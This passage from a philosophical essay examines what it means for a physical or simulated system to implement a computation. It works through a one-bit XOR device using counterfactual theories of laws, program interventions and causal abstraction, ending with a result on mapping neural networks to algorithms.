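The XOR law satisfies the XOR truth table in all six cases. The NAND law satisfies it in five and fails at (1,0), where s and the input are both 0. The list law satisfies it only in the three transitions of the actual run. So all three laws implement XOR if U is the set of visited states, but only the XOR law does if U is all six states.

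These counts don't measure how close a system comes to implementing something. The list law satisfies the NAND table in four cases, but only because the list happens to hold a 1 where NAND would also give 1. Chalmers suggests that a strong conditional might need to hold only in "most" situations. That can allow for a device that falls into a furnace, but if it also allowed one wrong transition out of six, the NAND law would implement XOR.

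### Three readings of "had s been 0 at step 1"

The device is never in state (1,0). There are at least three ways to suppose that it was.

- *Forward*: leave the earlier history alone, set s to 0 at step 1 and let the law run from there. Under the XOR law the device goes from (1,0) to (2,0) to (3,1), so s ends at 1 and not at 0. The law fails once, between (0,0) and (1,0).
- *Backtracking*: look for an earlier state from which the law leads to (1,0). Under the XOR law, (0,1) does, so s would have started at 1. The law never fails, but the past is different.
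- *General*: take every state that fits the description, and accept a conditional only if it holds for all of them. Chalmers's strong conditional works like this.

Under the XOR law, s would have ended at 1 on both the forward and backtracking readings, but the two readings give it different starting values. The general reading gives the same final value if the inputs are fixed, because then only one complete state fits the description. If the inputs could also have been different, many states have s at 0 after one step. Among these, s ends at 1 if the remaining inputs are 0 and 1, but at 0 if they are 1 and 1. In that case, "Had s been 0 at step 1, it would have ended at 1" is true on the forward reading and false on the general one.

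The readings differ more under the list law. On the forward reading, the device goes from (1,0) to (2,1) to (3,0), and the recording continues as it would have without the change. The backtracking reading gives no answer, because both starting states lead to (1,1) and neither leads to (1,0).

There are two possible states at each step, so if both states at one step have the same successor, one state at the next step has no predecessor. This also happens under the NAND law, where an input of 0 sends both values of s to 1, so no state leads to (2,0). Only (2,0) leads to (3,1), so (3,1) can't be reached from any starting state either. Of the six states after the start, all six can be reached under the XOR law, four under the NAND law and three under the list law.

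Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update together by a local rule, have the same feature. Mathematicians call a configuration with no predecessor a Garden of Eden. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid with one live cell and an empty grid both become empty at the next step. Edward Moore proved in 1962 that when a rule merges configurations like this, some other configurations must be Gardens of Eden. The rule still determines what a Garden of Eden turns into, so a programmer can enter one and run it. But in a world consisting only of the automaton, it could occur only at the beginning.

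Unreachable states like this one have to count when we ask what a system computes, at least if a recording is not to pass. Among the states that some start reaches, the list law fails to match the XOR table only at (0,1), and if s could not have started at 1 either, it fails nowhere. This favours the forward reading, on which it does not matter how the system got into the state. Campbell and Yang also set that question aside when they imagine God's hand reaching into the solar system and repositioning the planets. But when the hypothesis is about a whole world, there is nothing outside it from which a hand could reach in, and someone who asks how the world itself could have been in the other state has to give up either the law or the past.

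### Small miracles and slightly different pasts

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, illustrates this choice with a blink. Suppose that determinism is true and that you did not blink a moment ago. Three claims about what would have happened if you had blinked seem plausible.

1. The distant past would have been the same.
2. The laws of nature would still have been true.
3. Anything that follows from what would have been true would also have been true.

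But the distant past and the laws together entail that you did not blink. So if you had blinked, you would not have blinked.

Dorr argues that counterfactuals make sense in deterministic worlds, since people have no trouble with questions about simple ones made of dominoes or billiard balls, such as which dominoes would ring a bell if they fell. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, adds that many good scientific explanations use counterfactuals, so even someone who thinks nobody can choose otherwise in a deterministic world should want to keep them.

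In papers from 1979 and 1981, David Lewis did not require our laws to hold without exception. On his account, history would have been the same until at most a few seconds before the blink. Then a small miracle, a local exception to one of our laws, would have occurred, probably somewhere in your head, and everything afterwards would have followed our laws again. The forward reading of the one-bit device is a simple case of this, with the miracle between steps 0 and 1.

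Lewis did not think this gave people the power to break laws. He accepted that you can do things such that, if you did them, a law would have been broken, but he denied that your act would break the law or cause it to be broken. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends him against Peter van Inwagen's charge that free action would then require an ability to perform miracles, but also argues that Lewis's view of laws leaves him unable to rule that ability out.

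Dorr keeps the laws and gives up the exact past. On this view, if you had blinked, the world would have been different all the way back, but only in microscopic ways. Lewis had doubted that two deterministic worlds could stay just a little different for long, since small differences soon grow into large ones. Dorr replies that the best deterministic theories in physics are continuous, so for any finite stretch of history and any margin, however small, some other initial state keeps the world within that margin of ours throughout. And because small differences grow quickly, the worlds that stay this close until just before the blink diverge in many ways soon afterwards. When someone spins a roulette wheel, for example, there is for each number a lawful world that matches ours almost perfectly up to the spin and in which the ball lands on that number. Dorr admits that this does not always work.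 For a big comet to have hit Washington yesterday, its path would have had to be very different for weeks or perhaps years.

This defence is less useful in worlds made of bits, because no state is only slightly different from s = 0. The device's past is therefore either the same or the opposite. A large digital world may have enough low-order bits to imitate small differences, but nothing guarantees that it will. Under the list law, changing the initial state would not help at all.

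Dorr's main argument against miracles concerns a philosopher, Frank, who has spent his career defending L, a simple deterministic law that is true. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, L would have been false, and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. Dorr finds this absurd. He finds it much easier to accept that the early universe would have been different, because any fact about it that rules out the glass of water would be far too complicated for anyone to state in physical terms, let alone defend.

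Dorr's case depends on the laws being simple and the initial conditions complicated. He accepts that in a world where this was reversed, counterfactuals would hold the initial conditions fixed and change the laws. The list law on a long run is such a case, since the start is one bit and the law needs a stored value for every step. Where both are simple, Dorr concedes that some conclusions as odd as the one about Frank are unavoidable, but he doubts that such worlds could contain people, who are complicated. This concession is a bigger problem for a Solomonoff-style reasoner, which gives its largest weights to short programs, where the law and the start are both simple. Dorr does allow that people could exist in simple worlds that contain every possible arrangement of matter, much like Hutter's string of counting numbers. He argues that no simple fact about the start of such a world would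 settle what a particular person in it does.

Gallow thinks both sides give up something they should keep, and illustrates this with bets. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. You should obviously take A. But suppose also that Lewis is right about counterfactuals and that you follow causal decision theory, which recommends the act that would bring about the best expected outcome.

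- If you are going to take A, you will get $10. Had you taken B, there would have been a miracle and you would have got $11.
- If you are going to take B, you will get $1. Had you taken A, there would have been a miracle and you would have got nothing.

Either way B looks better, so the theory recommends B. A bet on the initial conditions of the universe, with the same payoffs, raises the same problem for Dorr's theory. Gallow solves this by rejecting the third assumption in the list above. On this view, if you had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle and the initial conditions would have been the same, but it does not follow that everything these two facts jointly entail would have been true.

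For the one-bit device, this means that two conditionals are true: if s had been 0 at step 1, the XOR law would have held, and if s had been 0 at step 1, s would have started at 0. Each is true separately, but no single history through (1,0) has both features. That may be acceptable for choosing bets, but tracing what the device would have done requires a single history. Gallow's account also presupposes a structure of causal influence, which specifies what depends on what, and a history alone does not supply one.

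None of this matters much for whether a region implements an algorithm. Implementation concerns what the system does after it enters a state, and the forward and backtracking readings agree about that where both give an answer, as under the XOR law. They can disagree about the rest of the world. Dorr imagines a universe that begins perfectly mirror-symmetric, under laws that preserve the symmetry. If we keep the laws and the initial symmetry, your mirror counterpart would have raised an arm if you had raised yours. On Lewis's account, a small miracle in your head need not affect your counterpart at all. Dorr accepts that your counterpart would have done the same as you, even though neither of you causes the other's action. The two approaches could therefore differ about what an agent's copy elsewhere in the world would do.

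### Real laws and more than one possible state

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about which law the device follows. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, makes this an explicit requirement. Mallah wants to count the computations in a physical world, hoping to derive quantum probabilities from the number of observers who see each outcome. This requires a definition of implementation that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Like Chalmers, Mallah requires the system to make the correct formal transitions from *any* possible initial state that the map covers. Mallah adds that physical laws must guarantee this, and that these laws cannot just be summaries of how states are related but "must actually exist, just as physical states do".

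The requirement rules out the claim that an N-bit clock implements every N-bit computation. That claim can seem plausible because the clock counts up and returns to zero, so for any two states, it is in the first at some time and in the second at a later time. Suppose a computation needs 2 → 5 and 4 → 1. A 3-bit clock that reads 2 will read 5 three ticks later, which matches the first transition. But if it had read 4 at the earlier time, it would have read 7 at the later one, not 1, so it does not implement the computation.

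Mallah also distinguishes look-up tables from replays, which are easy to confuse. A computer that finds each next state in a huge look-up table, without skipping steps, legitimately implements the computation because the table includes entries for states that the run never enters. A system that replays a movie of the right activity lacks those entries and does not implement it. For the one-bit device, a look-up table would need all six transitions, while the list holds only the values that came up. Mallah considers Maudlin's Olympia an intermediate case. A computer that derails on the wrong input no longer implements the original computation, but it implements a related one, which may be enough for consciousness.

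Philosophers disagree over the demand for real laws. In what Chen calls reformed Humeanism, the only fundamental facts are the contents of space and time, and the laws are the axioms of the system that best summarises them, balancing simplicity against informativeness. If the XOR and NAND laws summarise the device's history equally well, a Humean has no further fact to break the tie. Someone who agrees with Mallah can say that one of the two is the real law, but no observation of that world would reveal which. Maudlin takes the realist side in *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations*, written in 1989, arguing that anyone who wants counterfactuals to be true or false must accept laws among the "furniture of the world". According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Metaphysics Within Physics*, he evaluates many counterfactuals by picking a time,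 altering the state at that time, and applying the fundamental laws to get a later state, which is the forward reading.

Counterfactuals require many possible physical states consistent with the laws, as well as the real laws themselves. Mallah notes that this would still be true in a timeless physics, where the transitions of a computation would link regions instead of moments. Without those possible states, the counterfactuals would have nothing to describe. A world program seems to fail this condition because it prints exactly one history.

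### Which part of the program is the law?

The XOR program contains a rule, three inputs and a starting value. If only the rule is law, one can keep it and vary the rest, but the program does not label its parts this way.

The same question arises in physics. Maudlin discusses Bas van Fraassen's example of a world that obeys Newton's laws and contains only golden spheres in stable orbits, with small iron cubes lying on them. Everything gold in this world is spherical, but van Fraassen says this is not a law, because with slightly different initial conditions some spheres would have collided and changed shape. Maudlin replies that this begs the question, because anyone who thinks it *is* a law will say that those initial conditions are impossible. He thinks a better reason to deny that it is a law is that Newton's laws and the initial conditions already explain why the gold is spherical, so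 no further law is needed. This shows that the extra law is unnecessary, but not that it would be wrong to add it.

Chen goes further and allows an initial condition to be a law. The Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a state of low entropy, can count as a fundamental law on both Humean and anti-Humean views. Chen's example of a strongly deterministic theory, the Everettian Wentaculus, combines a deterministic law of motion for the quantum state of the universe with a simple law that picks out one initial state. If we instead treat the initial state as a contingent fact, the actual history is the same, but the theory allows other histories. Chen says that under certain assumptions no evidence could settle whether our world is strongly deterministic.

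The table shows four ways to divide the XOR program and what each implies for the conditional "if s had been 0 at step 1, it would have been 0 at step 2."

| Counts as law | Can vary | Possible histories | Is the conditional true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, the inputs and the start | Nothing | 1 | Only vacuously |
| The rule and the inputs | The start | 2 | Yes |
| The rule | The start and the inputs | 16 | Not always; the second input might be 1 |
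| The machine that runs the program | The whole program | As many as there are programs for the machine | Not always; the gate might be NAND |

The conditional here covers every history that the division allows. The bottom row resembles an ordinary computer, where the program is part of the hardware's initial state. The inputs are contingent under some of these divisions and necessary under others, and under one of them even the gate is contingent. The division between law and initial state therefore determines which counterfactuals there are, even though the world program's output is the same in all four cases.

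Dorr's appeal to simplicity offers a way to choose. In a run of a thousand steps, the XOR rule takes a few bits and applies at every step, while the inputs take a thousand bits and the device reads each one once, so it is natural to call the rule a law and the inputs initial conditions. This convention is sensible, and it may be what people have in mind when they see a device in a program. But like the preference for short programs, it gives no way to choose between XOR and NAND, and it depends on the program's text. Since the XOR program has no free inputs, an optimising compiler could compute all its results in advance and replace it with the list program, because the two are equivalent for the compiler's purposes. One could edit a line of the text, but this again requires deciding which line stands for the state and which for the law.

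If we don't divide the program at all, "had s been 0 at step 1" no longer describes another state that the same law could act on. The program's value at step 1 is the XOR of 0 and 1, which is a mathematical fact, so supposing that the value was 0 means supposing that this calculation had a different result. The supposition is now a logical counterfactual rather than an ordinary one about the state of a device.

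## Intervening on the program that generates the world

The value of s at step 1 is a mathematical fact about the XOR program, but anyone can still change the line that sets it, run the edited program and see what it prints. The result is a fact about a slightly different program, so nobody has to suppose that the XOR of 0 and 1 is something other than 1, or decide which part of the program is the law.

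*From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard, 2017) makes this precise for Turing machines whose tape stores the values of a set of variables. An intervention is a computable function that takes a program's code and returns the code of a new program in which chosen variables keep chosen values for the whole run.

1. At the start, it adds instructions that write the chosen values.
2. Before every original instruction, it adds a check. If the instruction would write to a chosen variable, the machine carries out the rest of the instruction but leaves that value alone.

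"If A were the case, B would be" is then true if the program, edited to make A true, halts with B true. In a simple example from the blog post *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs*, a program sets x to 4, sets y to 2x + 3, and returns x² + y, which is 27. If we hold x at 2, y becomes 7 and the result is 11. If we hold y at 0 instead, x stays at 4, because the edit affects only what the program computes from y, and the result is 16.

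Icard also defines causation between variables. X is a *direct cause* of Y if there are two interventions that fix every variable except Y, differ only in the value they give X, and leave Y with different values. This relation is only semi-decidable: an algorithm can confirm every case in which it holds, but no algorithm can rule out every case in which it doesn't.

- To confirm that X directly causes Y, try all the pairs of interventions that differ only in X, taking turns between the runs so that one that never halts does not block the others. If some pair gives different values of Y, the search will eventually find it.
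- To see that no algorithm can always give the negative answer, take any Turing machine M and write a program that runs M on the value of X and stores the result in Y. X is a direct cause of Y exactly when M does not compute a constant function, and no algorithm can decide that for every M.

We can check every case by hand for the one-bit device, but in a large world program we may find many dependencies without ever being able to show that two variables are independent.

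### Alf, Bea and Cam

Interventions on programs do not follow the usual logic of counterfactuals. Icard's example involves Alf and two neighbours, Bea and Cam. If Alf were in trouble, each neighbour would want to help unless the other was already helping. Each looks once, sees nobody helping, and prepares to go without looking again. Let A mean that Alf is in trouble, B and C that Bea and Cam go to help, and D and E that Bea and Cam intend to. All five variables start at 0, and the program has four lines.

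1. If A = 1 and C = 0, set D to 1.
2. If A = 1 and B = 0, set E to 1.
3. Set B to D.
4. Set C to E.

If we hold A at 1, the first two lines set both intentions and the last two send both neighbours. If we hold A and B at 1, line 2 does nothing because B is already 1, so E stays at 0 and Cam stays at home. So if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would not go.

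This violates *composition*, the principle that if A would lead to both B and C, then A and B together would lead to C. Composition holds in structural equation models, the standard formal models of causation, which have one equation for each variable. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and solving the equations again. If setting A = 1 already gives B = 1, then also replacing B's equation with "B = 1" doesn't change the solution, so C keeps its value. The closest-world account of Stalnaker and Lewis also implies composition, because if B is true in all the closest worlds where A is true, those are also the closest worlds where A and B are both true.

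In the program, B is 0 when line 2 reads it and 1 at the end, and the intervention overrides both values. Ibeling and Icard (2018) acknowledge in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* that the example no longer works if B has a separate variable for each time, because holding the later one at 1 would make no difference to Cam. But they think requiring time labels everywhere is too strict, partly because people use programs whose inner workings they do not understand. An image generator might produce clouds and a blue sky when asked for a cityscape, but no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky.

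The requirement seems reasonable for a world program, because a history already comes in steps. Without time labels, composition fails even for the one-bit device. Suppose the XOR program stores s in a single variable, overwrites it at each step and copies each value to a record. The record is 0, 1, 1, 0, and s ends at 0. If we hold s at 0, the value it ends with anyway, the record becomes 0, 0, 0, 0. The NAND and list programs would give the same record under this edit, so we can't use it to identify the gate.

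### Editing the one-bit device

Now give each time step its own variable, from s0 to s3. The table shows the whole history under each edit.

| Edit | XOR program | NAND program | List program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Hold s1 at 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Hold s2 at 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

Holding s1 at 0 gives (s2, s3) = (0, 1) in the XOR program and (1, 0) in the other two. Holding s2 at 0 gives s3 = 1 in the XOR and NAND programs and 0 in the list program. Together, these two interventions distinguish three programs that print the same history, though holding s0 at 1 would alone be enough. The results match those the three laws gave on the forward reading, but this time we had to choose variables instead of a law.

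The choice of variables also affects which values count as causes. In the XOR program, each value of s is a direct cause of the next, while in the list program none is. In the NAND program, whether s1 is a direct cause of s2 depends on how the code stores the inputs. The input at the second step is 0, so NAND gives 1 whatever s1 is. If that 0 is a constant in the code, s1 is not a direct cause of s2. If the input has its own variable, an intervention can set it to 1, and then s2 depends on s1.

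### How little the history rules out

These edits identify the program only because there were three candidates. Ibeling and Icard (2018) show how many others there could be. They look for a complete set of axioms, from which every principle that holds for all programs of a given kind follows. For deterministic programs that always halt, the axioms require very little beyond ordinary logic. They say that a variable that an intervention holds at a value has that value at the end, and that each intervention has exactly one outcome. They do not include composition. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) extends the approach to programs that use random numbers.

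The completeness proof shows how to write a program that satisfies any given finite set of conditionals consistent with these axioms. The program works by detecting interventions.

1. The program tries to flip each variable. If the value doesn't change, an intervention must be holding it.
2. The program compares the held variables and their values with a table in its own code.
3. It writes whatever outcome the table gives for that case.

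For s0, s1, s2 and s3, there are 80 ways to hold one or more of the bits fixed. Together these leave 104 bits that can each be 0 or 1 in the table, so there are 2¹⁰⁴ possible tables, or about 2 × 10³¹. For each table, some program matches it and ends with 0, 1, 1, 0 when nobody intervenes.

Few people would accept a program that detects interventions as a model of how the world works. In *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, Ibeling and Icard (2019) describe a better-behaved class of programs, each of which writes every variable only once and produces a full set of values under any computable intervention. In these programs, holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else, and the variables are ordered in time so that each can influence only later ones. Ibeling and Icard prove that these programs correspond exactly to structural equation models with computable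 equations, so composition holds again.

Requirements like these greatly reduce the number of tables for the one-bit device.

| Requirement | Tables that fit the history |
|---|---|
| The axioms for all deterministic programs that halt | 2¹⁰⁴ |
| Each value depends only on earlier values, as in a structural equation model | 2,048 |
| Each value depends only on the one just before it | 8 |
| The same gate acts at every step, on the inputs 1, 0, 1 | 2 |

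The two that remain are XOR and NAND. These requirements are sensible for a causal model, but they are assumptions about the process that produced the history, and the history would be the same if they were false. Ibeling and Icard (2019) call two programs *weakly equivalent* if they give the same values when nobody intervenes, and *equivalent* if they also give the same values under every computable intervention. The XOR, NAND and list programs are weakly equivalent but not equivalent.

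### Different code with the same output

A fourth program computes the run in scratch variables t0 to t3, using an XOR gate, and then copies the results to s0 to s3 for printing.

| Edit to the copying program | History of s |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Hold s1 at 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Hold s2 at 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Hold t1 at 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Hold t2 at 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

Editing s has no later effect, as in the list program, but editing t gives the same results as editing s in the XOR program. So whether this program contains an XOR gate or plays back a recording depends on which variables we take to be the device's bit. The implementation map does not settle this, because everyone agreed on it for the printed values, and the scratch variables do not appear in the history.

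Knowing how the device would respond to every possible input would not be enough either. Another program could compute each value of s directly from the inputs, setting it to 1 if an odd number of the inputs so far were 1 and to 0 otherwise. This program gives the same output as the XOR program on all eight input sequences. But if we hold s1 at 0, it prints 0, 0, 1, 0, because it doesn't use s1 to compute s2. It resembles Chalmers's input memory, which produces the right outputs from a record of the inputs.

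A recording can also behave like a gate. Compressed recordings often store only the changes from one moment to the next. For example, 0, 1, 1, 0 becomes a starting 0 followed by 1, 0, 1, where 1 means "flip the bit" and 0 means "leave it". The playback program XORs the current bit with the next entry to get the next bit. The entries are the same as the device's inputs, so the playback program is line for line the same as the XOR program. If we hold s1 at 0, all the later values change, just as one damaged frame in a compressed video can spoil the frames after it. We therefore can't use interventions to distinguish an XOR device from a recording of its output stored in this way.

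Programming language researchers have found the same dependence on code. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) presents a language with a built-in operator for interventions and compares two expressions. One calls a function whenever it needs the result, while the other names the result and refers to that name. The paper proves that swapping one expression for the other never changes what a program returns unless the program uses the intervention operator. With the operator, a program can return 1 when it contains the first expression and 0 when it contains the second.

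The operator also works only on values that have names. In the expression 2 × (x + 2), a user can intervene on x but not on x + 2, unless they first rewrite the program to name it. A programmer who tidies a world program by removing such names also removes some of its counterfactuals, even though the output stays the same. Software does this kind of tidying too. The blog post *Does the simulation argument even need simulations?* points out that practically every system that runs programs reorders instructions and removes code that does not affect the result, usually without the programmer asking.

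### Is the code part of the hypothesis?

None of this is a problem for someone who thinks that a hypothesis about the world includes the code. On this view, the XOR and list programs are different hypotheses about how the world produces its history, so we should expect them to imply different counterfactuals. Programmers already reason about code causally when they look for the line that caused a bug. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that anyone who uses a computational model to explain something must read it causally, if only implicitly. For a Turing machine, they suggest interventions like Icard's, with the tape cells as the variables.

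This reply is consistent and gives the counterfactuals definite truth values. But no observation can favour one of these programs over another, so a reasoner's belief about what s2 would have been if s1 had been 0 depends entirely on how much weight the reasoner gave each program at the start. Ibeling and Icard also caution in their 2019 paper that a program that generates the right data need not be a causal model of where the data came from. There should be some reason to think its parts correspond to parts of the real process. Their restrictions on programs only identify which ones could be causal models.

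Scientists who study cause and effect often face a similar problem, because two variables can have the same correlation whichever one is the cause. If patients who take a drug tend to have high blood pressure, the drug may raise blood pressure, high blood pressure may lead people to take it, or an illness may cause both. With more variables, scientists can sometimes infer the direction of causation from the data. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) proves a similar result for programs made of rules with probabilities. Under certain conditions, any two such programs with the same probability distribution also give the same probabilities after any intervention on a single variable.

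One of these conditions is *faithfulness*, which requires every statistical independence in the data to reflect the structure of the causal graph. Wurm and colleagues warn that deterministic dependencies often violate it. Suppose A causes B and B causes C, and A completely determines B. Once we know A, B can no longer vary, so B and C are independent given A even though B causes C. They therefore exclude rules with probability 1. In a deterministic world program, every variable has only one possible value, so every variable is statistically independent of every other, whatever its code, and the method has no statistical dependencies to use.

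The objection that program structure may be an artefact of the programming language is harder to answer. Even if a reasoner fixes one language, the text of a program doesn't determine what an intervention on it does until someone specifies how the language handles interventions, and there is more than one reasonable way to do this. Suppose a program sets x to 0, then sets y to x, and we ask what y would be if x were 1. If the language computes y when it reaches that line, and the intervention changes x only afterwards, y is still 0. Tavares and colleagues want the answer to be 1, so their language stores the definition of y instead of its value and recomputes y after the change. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) proposes a new way to interpret programs in two existing languages, because the established interpretations let beliefs change when someone merely considers additional,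 unobserved effects. The new interpretation also changes how these languages handle interventions.

The choice of variables may be just as arbitrary. Geiger and colleagues show that one can describe the same system with different variables without losing any information, and that holding one variable fixed in the first description may mean replacing several functions in the second. For the one-bit device, we could list either the values of s or the changes between them. If we hold s1 at 0 in the list of values, the history becomes 0, 0, 1, 0. To get this history from the list of changes, we would have to alter two entries, turning 1, 0, 1 into 0, 1, 1. Both lists describe the history equally well, so we can't tell from the history alone whether we made one edit or two.

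Interventions can also fail to show what a region computes even when everyone agrees on the code and the variables. The blog post *Monk Treehouse* (2018) imagines monks who run a program P by moving heavy stones around a treehouse. To keep the treehouse balanced, they run a different program on the other side, and they have proved that the weights will always match. The monks are clearly running P. But if we move one stone to represent a different symbol in P, the treehouse falls down, and we never see what P would have done next. Even if the treehouse stayed up, the monks would check their work and put the stone back.

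A world program could behave similarly to the one-bit device by computing s twice and stopping if the two copies disagree. Holding only one copy of s1 at 0 would then stop the run, so we would have to change both copies to see how the gate responds. In the treehouse, we might have to change every calculation of the stone's position, including those the monks use to check it. Someone looking for one simulation of P may therefore have to find all the others that interact with it.

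## When a change in the world is a change in the computation

In the treehouse, changing one symbol of P may require moving several stones at once. Most computers pose a similar problem. A world program may have variables for cells or particles but none for "the register of this computer", so to set the register to 0 and see what follows, we first have to know which changes to the cells or particles would do that. Causal abstraction is a theory of how changes at one level correspond to changes at another, and Geiger and colleagues base an account of implementation on it.

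### Matching interventions at two levels

The theory describes both levels as *causal models*, here structural equation models, in which each variable's equation is its mechanism. Run(M) is the full list of values that a model M gives. A *hard intervention* holds variables at constant values, as we did with s1.

Now take a low-level model L of the cells and a high-level model H of the computation. An *exact transformation* from L to H is a pair of maps. The map τ turns values of the low-level variables into values of the high-level ones, and ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers, they must satisfy

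τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where Lᵢ is L after the intervention i. We can change the cells, run the world and translate the outcome, or we can translate the change and run the computation, and both ways must give the same values. Dehghani's equation for implementation has the same form, but it compares states and this one compares interventions. Some changes to the cells may have no counterpart in the computation, but every intervention on the computation must have at least one counterpart in the cells.

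In a *constructive abstraction*, each high-level variable has its own block of low-level variables, and the blocks do not overlap. A map for each block gives the value of the high-level variable, and ω covers the interventions that set whole blocks. Some low-level variables may belong to no block, and some settings of a block may have no high-level meaning. This definition can handle a device that computes s twice and stops if the copies disagree. Both copies go in one block, where (0,0) means s is 0 and (1,1) means s is 1. The mixed settings have no high-level meaning, so changing only one copy does not count as setting s.

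### The one-bit device in two cells

Suppose that the one-bit device's world has two cells, x and y, instead of a variable s, and that s is 0 when the cells are equal and 1 when they differ. Both cells start at 0. At each step y flips, while x flips only if the input is 0. With the inputs 1, 0, 1, the pair (x, y) goes through (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), so s is 0, 1, 1, 0 as before, although neither cell has this history by itself.

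The low-level model has variables x0 to x3 and y0 to y3. The high-level model is the XOR program with variables s0 to s3. The block for s1 consists of x1 and y1, and the table shows every way of setting that block.

| Setting of (x1, y1) | Value of s1 | Cells at steps 2 and 3 | History of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1), as on the run | 1 | (1,0), (1,1) | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | (0,1), (0,0) | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
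| (0,0) | 0 | (1,1), (1,0) | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | (0,0), (0,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

There are two ways to set s1 to 0 and two ways to set it to 1, and the later values of s always match the XOR program. Changing (0,1) to (1,0) alters both cells at that step and every later one, but it is not a change in the computation.

The match holds for the other blocks too. An input of 0 flips both cells, so it doesn't change whether they are equal. An input of 1 flips only y, so equal cells become different and different cells become equal. For all four settings of the cells, the new s is therefore the XOR of the old s and the input. We can leave each of the four blocks alone or set it in four ways, so ω covers 5⁴ = 625 interventions on the cells, including the one that changes nothing. These correspond to 3⁴ = 81 interventions on s.

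Setting x1 to 1 and leaving y1 alone is not one of the 625. It would make the cells equal on this run, because y1 is 1. But if y had started at 1, y1 would be 0, and the same change would make the cells differ. So "set x1 to 1" does not mean "set s1 to 0", although it has that effect on this run.

The right map also depends on how the rest of the system uses a block. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built neural network in which two units both hold 0 if a pair of binary inputs match. If the inputs differ, one unit holds 1 and the other holds 0. The rest of the network uses only the sum of the two units, so if we set both to 1, it responds as it would to inputs that differ. A map on which equal units mean "match" is therefore wrong, although it gives the right answer for every pair of inputs.

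### Redrawing the variables

Now suppose the computation also includes a clock bit, t, which goes 0, 1, 0, 1. The cell y has this history, so it can serve as the clock. But s depends on both cells, x and y, so s and t can't have separate blocks. A *translation* solves this problem by describing the same system with new variables, so that each setting of the old variables corresponds to exactly one setting of the new ones. We can replace x and y with s and y, because s and y together determine x.

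In the translated model, setting s1 to 0 does not change the clock. In the cells, this copies the value of y1 into x1. It is not a hard intervention on the cells, because it does not set x1 to a constant. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses the same change of variables to show how a hard intervention in one description can become a copying operation in another.

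Geiger and colleagues define a system as implementing a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. Whether a system meets this definition depends on which translations are allowed, and they leave that open.

One of their examples shows how much this choice matters. A circuit takes two pairs of bits and computes whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the bits match in both pairs or in neither. One gate checks whether the first pair matches, another checks the second pair, and a third checks whether the two results agree. An alternative circuit also checks whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use the result. Instead, a single gate with four inputs computes the answer.

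No part of the alternative circuit registers whether the second pair match. We can still work it out by comparing the unused result with the answer, and this comparison defines a translation under which the alternative circuit implements the three-gate algorithm. But "set the first result to 0" is now a complicated operation, because we have to set the unused result to 0 and also replace the four-input gate with one that outputs 1 when the second pair differ. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people would say the alternative circuit doesn't really run the three-gate algorithm.

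### Every algorithm for the same task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove under five assumptions that this problem is almost universal if we allow all translations. They study neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers, each holding a list of numbers called activations. Each layer gets its own translation. The interventions are swaps, called *interchange interventions*. We run the network on a different input, take a variable's value from that run, and put it into the current run.

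- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one. Texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when their weights are random real numbers.
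- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

Given these assumptions, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under some set of translations. Sutter and colleagues summarise this as mapping any network to any algorithm, but the last assumption limits it to algorithms that compute the same function as the network. A network that computes XOR implements every XOR algorithm that fits into it, however it actually arrives at its answers, but it does not implement NAND.

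The proof constructs the translations one layer at a time.

1. Only countably many activations ever come up in a layer, even after swaps in earlier layers. Since there are uncountably many real numbers, we can choose new coordinates for the layer so that every single coordinate has a different value for each of these activations.
2. Any one coordinate now identifies the state of the whole layer. Give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, and let its map look up the value that the variable should have in that state.
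3. A swap can combine coordinates from different runs into something that has not come up before. The translation is still free to match this combination with any unused activations, so choose some that lead to the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. By the third assumption and the continuity of the network, there are uncountably many to choose from.
4. Go on to the next layer. The spare coordinates keep a record of the algorithm's earlier values.

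This works much like Chalmers's input memory. A layer that loses no information about its input contains a record of that input, and the map assigns the right state to each record. Chalmers's objection that the records would grow too fast does not apply here, because a single real number can hold a record of any length.

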